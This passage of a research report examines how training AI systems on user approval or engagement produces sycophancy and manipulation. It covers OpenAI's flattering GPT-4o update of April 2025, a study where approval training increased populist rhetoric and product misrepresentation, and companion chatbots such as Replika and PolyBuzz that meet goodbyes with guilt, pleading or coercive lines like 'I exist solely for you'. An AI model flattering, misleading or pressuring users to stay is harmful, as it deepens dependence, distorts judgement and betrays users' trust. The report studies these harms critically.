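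The change in political language is small but more consistent, and the most relevant to emotion. The study used GPT-4o to detect charged populist phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". One candidate's speech called him a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and said he opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward.

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, defined only by characteristics such as age, sex and income. Populist language increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, by 6 to 25 per cent of its original level. The other problems increased less consistently. With the second audience, added figures in election speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

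El and Zou also showed 38 real people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. So training on a simulated audience can produce text that people like better.

But deception can't explain much of that gain. The trained model misrepresented the product in 2.6 per cent of its pitches, compared with 2.3 per cent before training. That increase is far too small to produce a six-point lead, so the simulated customers must mostly have liked something else, probably the style. In this test, at least, deception looks more like an occasional side effect of training for approval than a requirement for success. El and Zou add that real customers might punish invented details if they could check them, which the simulated ones could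 not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory involved hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

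The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

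OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the signal contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company also found signs that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases.

The company's tests had missed the problem for different reasons:

- Its automated evaluations generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
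- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against a model that had learned to please people. It relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so such a model would do well on both.

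By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 2 per cent of them were as susceptible as the users in the simulation, that would be 10 million people, though there is no sign that GPT-4o singled anyone out.

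The public criticism doesn't necessarily contradict the successful trial. Most people may have liked the new version while a minority found it unbearable, or people may have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it after a few days. Either would fit OpenAI's explanation, but the company published no figures that could distinguish between them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

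Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer a version of their models that puts users' long-term well-being ahead of immediate approval. They admit that this is difficult, because regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear, few systems track either, and it is hard to tell which of many replies was responsible. A click, by contrast, is immediate and applies to a single reply. Anderson and colleagues also note that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when it became colder.

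### What flattery does to people

OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved, but not how it affected users. Myra Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence of how sycophancy affects users. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary of that work, models endorse users' questionable views of a situation far more often than people do, and sycophantic models make users less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model.

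In Cheng's experiments, participants read or received AI advice about personal conflicts, including some from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Unlike the simulations, this evidence comes from real people, who approved of answers that may harm them. If users give higher ratings to answers that make them more stubborn, a model trained on those ratings will tend to produce more such answers. The harm is much milder than in the therapy simulation, but the users who reward it are not just an unusually gullible 2 per cent.

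The experiments measured what people intended to do after brief exposure, and some participants may have apologised to their friends a day later anyway. Being willing to use a chatbot again is also very different from depending on it. A loyal friend who took the participant's side might have had the same effect, so the results don't show that AI flattery is stronger than human flattery.

### Flattery and strong feelings

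None of this research measured how intensely people felt, and flattery doesn't always make feelings stronger. The trained model's reply to the transplant patient was soothing because it gave the patient permission to stop worrying. Its reply to the gullible Mateo would probably have made him angrier. Both replies went along with what the user was already inclined to do. Training on approval could therefore calm anxious people and make angry people angrier, with little effect on the average intensity of users' feelings.

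OpenAI said its model had fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, which is the closest thing to real-world evidence that training on user approval can favour responses that stir stronger feelings. But the company gave no rates or examples, and it may have been describing what the model wrote rather than what users felt. The rise in populist language is better documented, but El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. Language models played the voters, so the result doesn't show that the speeches would make people angrier.

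The missing experiment is fairly simple. People with a real worry or grievance would talk to a version of the model from either before or after approval training, without knowing which. They would rate their feelings before the conversation, just after it and a week later. To find out whether the trained model was a superstimulus, the researchers would need a third group who talked to a sympathetic person instead.

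## Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character. Most make money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so the companies gain when people keep chatting. In a 2025 audit, five of these apps responded to more than a third of goodbyes with guilt, pleading or other pressure to stay. Experiments found that such replies keep people chatting, but not because they enjoy it. Similarly, in a month-long trial, people found a friendly chatbot less engaging over time but grew sadder about parting from it.

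### Collecting the goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in just under 12 per cent of conversations with two newer companions. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but a long conversation also gives these expressions more chances to appear for other reasons.

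In the main audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times on each of six apps, starting afresh each time so the companion had no history with the user. The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although GPT-4o sent them. Two members of the team then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

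They found manipulation in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The published average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of manipulative replies |
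|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3.2% |

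The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some replies must have used more than one tactic. The tactics also differ greatly in seriousness. Polite hosts also say "You're leaving already?", and the audit didn't measure how often human friends say it. The two harshest tactics, emotional neglect and coercive restraint, appeared in at most 13 per cent of the five apps' replies.

### What a plea to stay does

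In the first experiment, 1,161 people spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six prepared replies. The neutral reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five used wording from the audit, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" (emotional neglect) and "before you go, I want to say one more thing" (fear of missing out). People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

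In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges without taking part in it and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was blunter than in the earlier experiment. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
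| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large because people sent almost no messages after the neutral reply. With the "one more thing" reply, people stayed about 80 seconds longer and sent three or four more messages, averaging five words each.

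The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while "one more thing" opened a new topic. Almost anyone would answer a person who said "one more thing", so the experiment can't show that a chatbot is better at keeping people in a conversation than a human acquaintance is.

Much of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply from a chatbot, and 75 per cent of these people said again that they were leaving. About 43 per cent were polite, including one who suggested talking again after eight that evening. A company that measures only the number of messages and the time spent would count these exchanges as successes, and could select for chatbot replies that make it awkward to leave.

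Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger was linked to more messages and words for all five tactics, but not to more time in the chat, which suggests that people sent short retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. People rated these feelings only after the chat ended, so some who stayed for other reasons may have decided afterwards that they had been curious.

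Another experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment of further chatting unchanged at about 57. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

This reply was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation and did not measurably increase their intention to quit. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a 2026 summary of the research, curiosity has less effect on people when they suspect manipulation. But a company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would still have reason to prefer this reply to a clingy plea.

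None of the participants had a lasting relationship with Jessie. By contrast, the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt might affect those users much more than it affected the participants, who had been told to say goodbye.

### Trained, scripted or copied

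The tactics could have come from training that rewarded long conversations, from a developer's instructions, or from human writing that the models learned to imitate. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open, although they write that some apps "actively exploit" farewells. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, similarly say that manipulative chatbot behaviour in general can be deliberate or accidental, and that outsiders often can't tell which.

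The audit shows that companions behave this way with new users after only four exchanges, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship. Flourish didn't manipulate users, which shows that the behaviour is avoidable. But Flourish could differ from the others in its model, instructions, training or cast of characters, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

The chatbots could plausibly be copying human behavior and fiction, since people often protest when someone leaves and fiction is full of possessive lovers. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team chose popular characters at random. Some of these may have been written to be jealous or domineering, and users who picked them might want a dramatic farewell. In the experiment's restraint message, Jessie grabs the user by the arm, which reads like a stage direction from online role-play.

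Training could also favour these replies without anyone planning it, as OpenAI suspected had happened when training on users' clicks made GPT-4o more sycophantic. To find out whether it does, researchers would need the companies' instructions to their models, and versions of the models from before and after training on engagement. Without those, they could at least give several models the same character and compare their replies to a goodbye with those of human role-players.

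### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what happens when people return to a chatbot day after day. They varied how strongly a version of Meta's Llama sought a relationship with the user through behavior such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user.

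A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of friendly and distant replies. Adding it to the model's internal numbers makes the replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them more distant. The trial multiplied the vector by one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) to set the direction and strength of the effect. In tests, users could undo ordinary instructions by asking the chatbot to change its manner, but these requests hardly changed the vector's effect.

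The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these doses and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and half government policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale.

| Rating | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Change over the month |
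|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |

Engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5) rather than at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model had a dose of about 0.3. Companies' models may therefore already be close to the most appealing dose.

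The vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, sycophancy rose steeply as the vector's strength increased. Some of the apparent appeal of friendship may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, yet 44 per cent chose it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had used the chatbot only once. But relationship-seeking versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes on average than distant ones, so some people may have been being polite, as Jessie's users were.

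### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel compelled to play without enjoying it much. In the trial, participants came to like the relationship-seeking chatbot less but want it more, as measured by their sadness at parting.

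The split is smaller than this summary suggests. Sadness also rose among people who talked to a cold chatbot. Most of that rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose a paid routine that 93 per cent said they had enjoyed. The extra rise due to warmth was less than three points over the month, going by the published coefficient, and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Because the researchers paid people to return each day, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have come back unpaid.

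The researchers also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had gone up or down. They counted the 23 per cent who liked it less but wanted it more as showing signs of dependency. About 41 per cent of all participants liked the chatbot less over time and 68 per cent wanted it more, so 28 per cent would be expected to do both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The 23 per cent figure is therefore not alarming in itself.

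The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, and for every 11 who had personal talks with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of policy talks with a distant one.

The distinction between wanting and liking matters because superstimulus research on animals measures something closer to wanting. Tinbergen counted pecks, and nobody knows whether a goose enjoys rolling a giant egg. Most research on people instead measures how much they like something at first. Kirk's results suggest that such ratings could overstate how enjoyable a warm chatbot will be after a month, and miss any desire to keep using it that develops later. In the farewell experiments, a related gap appeared within minutes, when people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more.

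If companion chatbots are superstimuli, the effect is therefore more likely to appear in how often people return than in how much pleasure they report. But neither study compared a chatbot with a human friend, whose departure might cause far more sadness. Exaggerating friendliness also stops working fairly soon, as the peak at a moderate dose shows.

### Attention without the costs of company

Punya Mishra, who writes about technology and education, argues in *Irresistible by Design* (Mishra, 2025) that companion chatbots are superstimuli. People respond strongly to attention, patience and approval. Other people can give only so much of them, because they get tired, have troubles of their own and expect something in return. A chatbot can provide them without limit and adjust to whatever keeps each user talking. Like the gull's striped rod, it exaggerates the attractive features and leaves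 out the rest.

De Freitas makes a similar argument using attachment theory, which describes how people bond with their caregivers. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. He cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint.

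There is good evidence that people value this lack of friction. All 24 frequent users interviewed for *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) mentioned convenience, and many valued being able to turn to AI at any hour. The higher compassion ratings for AI-written replies also fit the argument.

But using a chatbot because it is convenient doesn't show that people respond to it more strongly than to a person. They may talk to it at three in the morning because their friends are asleep, and still prefer a friend when one is available. The Replika users had chosen a companion app, and some may have had few close relationships to compare it with. A fair test would make a sympathetic person as easy to reach as the chatbot and see which one people returned to.

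The farewell tactics also fit poorly with the argument, because a companion that pleads with its user brings back one of the burdens of human company. De Freitas suggests that the pleading may strengthen the bond, because users start to feel responsible for a companion that seems to need care. In his experiments, though, the needy reply kept people for the shortest time of the five replies and made them much more inclined to quit.

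The main reply to the superstimulus argument is that many users have little human comfort to give up for a chatbot. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support for *Engagement-Optimized Care*. Some had lost their insurance or faced long waits for therapy, and one couldn't afford a $200 session or even a discounted one. Others didn't want to burden their friends. One participant said of the chatbot, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". For that person, at least, the chatbot was a substitute for the human company they would have preferred.

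Experimental evidence supports part of this reply. Earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues found that companions reduce loneliness, apparently by making people feel heard. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) criticize the industry but accept that these apps may offer cheap and accessible support.

Kirk's trial found less benefit. Relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved mood straight after a conversation, but after a month they had made no measurable difference to emotional health or loneliness compared with distant ones. However, the participants were a cross-section of British adults rather than people in particular need of support, and the trial didn't compare talking to a chatbot with having nobody to talk to.

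Comfort and dependence can go together. Vecchione's participants said the chatbot helped them, but they also described relying on it and getting one-sided validation from it. Many kept using it despite these worries. People with few alternatives have more to gain from a companion chatbot, but they may also find it harder to leave one that resists goodbyes.

### How the law defines the wrong

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

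De Freitas and colleagues argue that farewell tactics fit the Act's idea of manipulation. The tactics may well fit, but an extra minute of chatting is hardly significant harm. The case would be stronger if repeated pleas had kept a user from sleep, work or other people. The ban covers techniques that have a distorting effect as well as those intended to have one, so a company couldn't escape it just by showing that it didn't intend the effect. The company could still dispute whether a pattern the model learned from fiction was "purposefully" manipulative.

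California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not prohibit chatbots from using guilt, pleading or other pressure to keep users chatting, so using these tactics when someone says goodbye appears to be legal under it.

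An earlier draft of California's SB 243 might have covered chatbots that resist a goodbye. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analysed a July 2025 version that required reasonable steps to stop a companion from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The analysis quoted a reply from the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a trained model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The final law dropped the engagement rule. In The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, James Steyer of the child-safety group Common Sense Media blames industry pressure for weakening the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the day he signed SB 243, but promised to build on the new law in 2026, according to DLA Piper (2025).

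China's rules come closest to covering manipulation when a user says goodbye. The government adopted its Interim Measures for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. World Internet Conference (2026) summarises them as banning emotional manipulation that induces users to make irrational decisions, and content that creates an emotional dependency capable of distorting real relationships. A single "leaving already?" probably wouldn't meet either description, but a companion that regularly begged its user not to go might.

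Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the draft rules also barred providers from obstructing a user who wanted to leave, and required them to end the service promptly when the user asked by button or keyword. Under that wording, "No, you're not going" would be a fairly clear violation if "I'm heading off now" counted as a request to exit. GMT8 Press suggests that the final measures kept at least the requirement for a convenient way to exit. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because a regulator can check whether the conversation ended without having to prove what the user felt or what the company intended.

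The draft may not cover every chatbot that people confide in. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it did not make clear whether it applied only to companions or to nearly all chatbots. In Kirk's survey, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.
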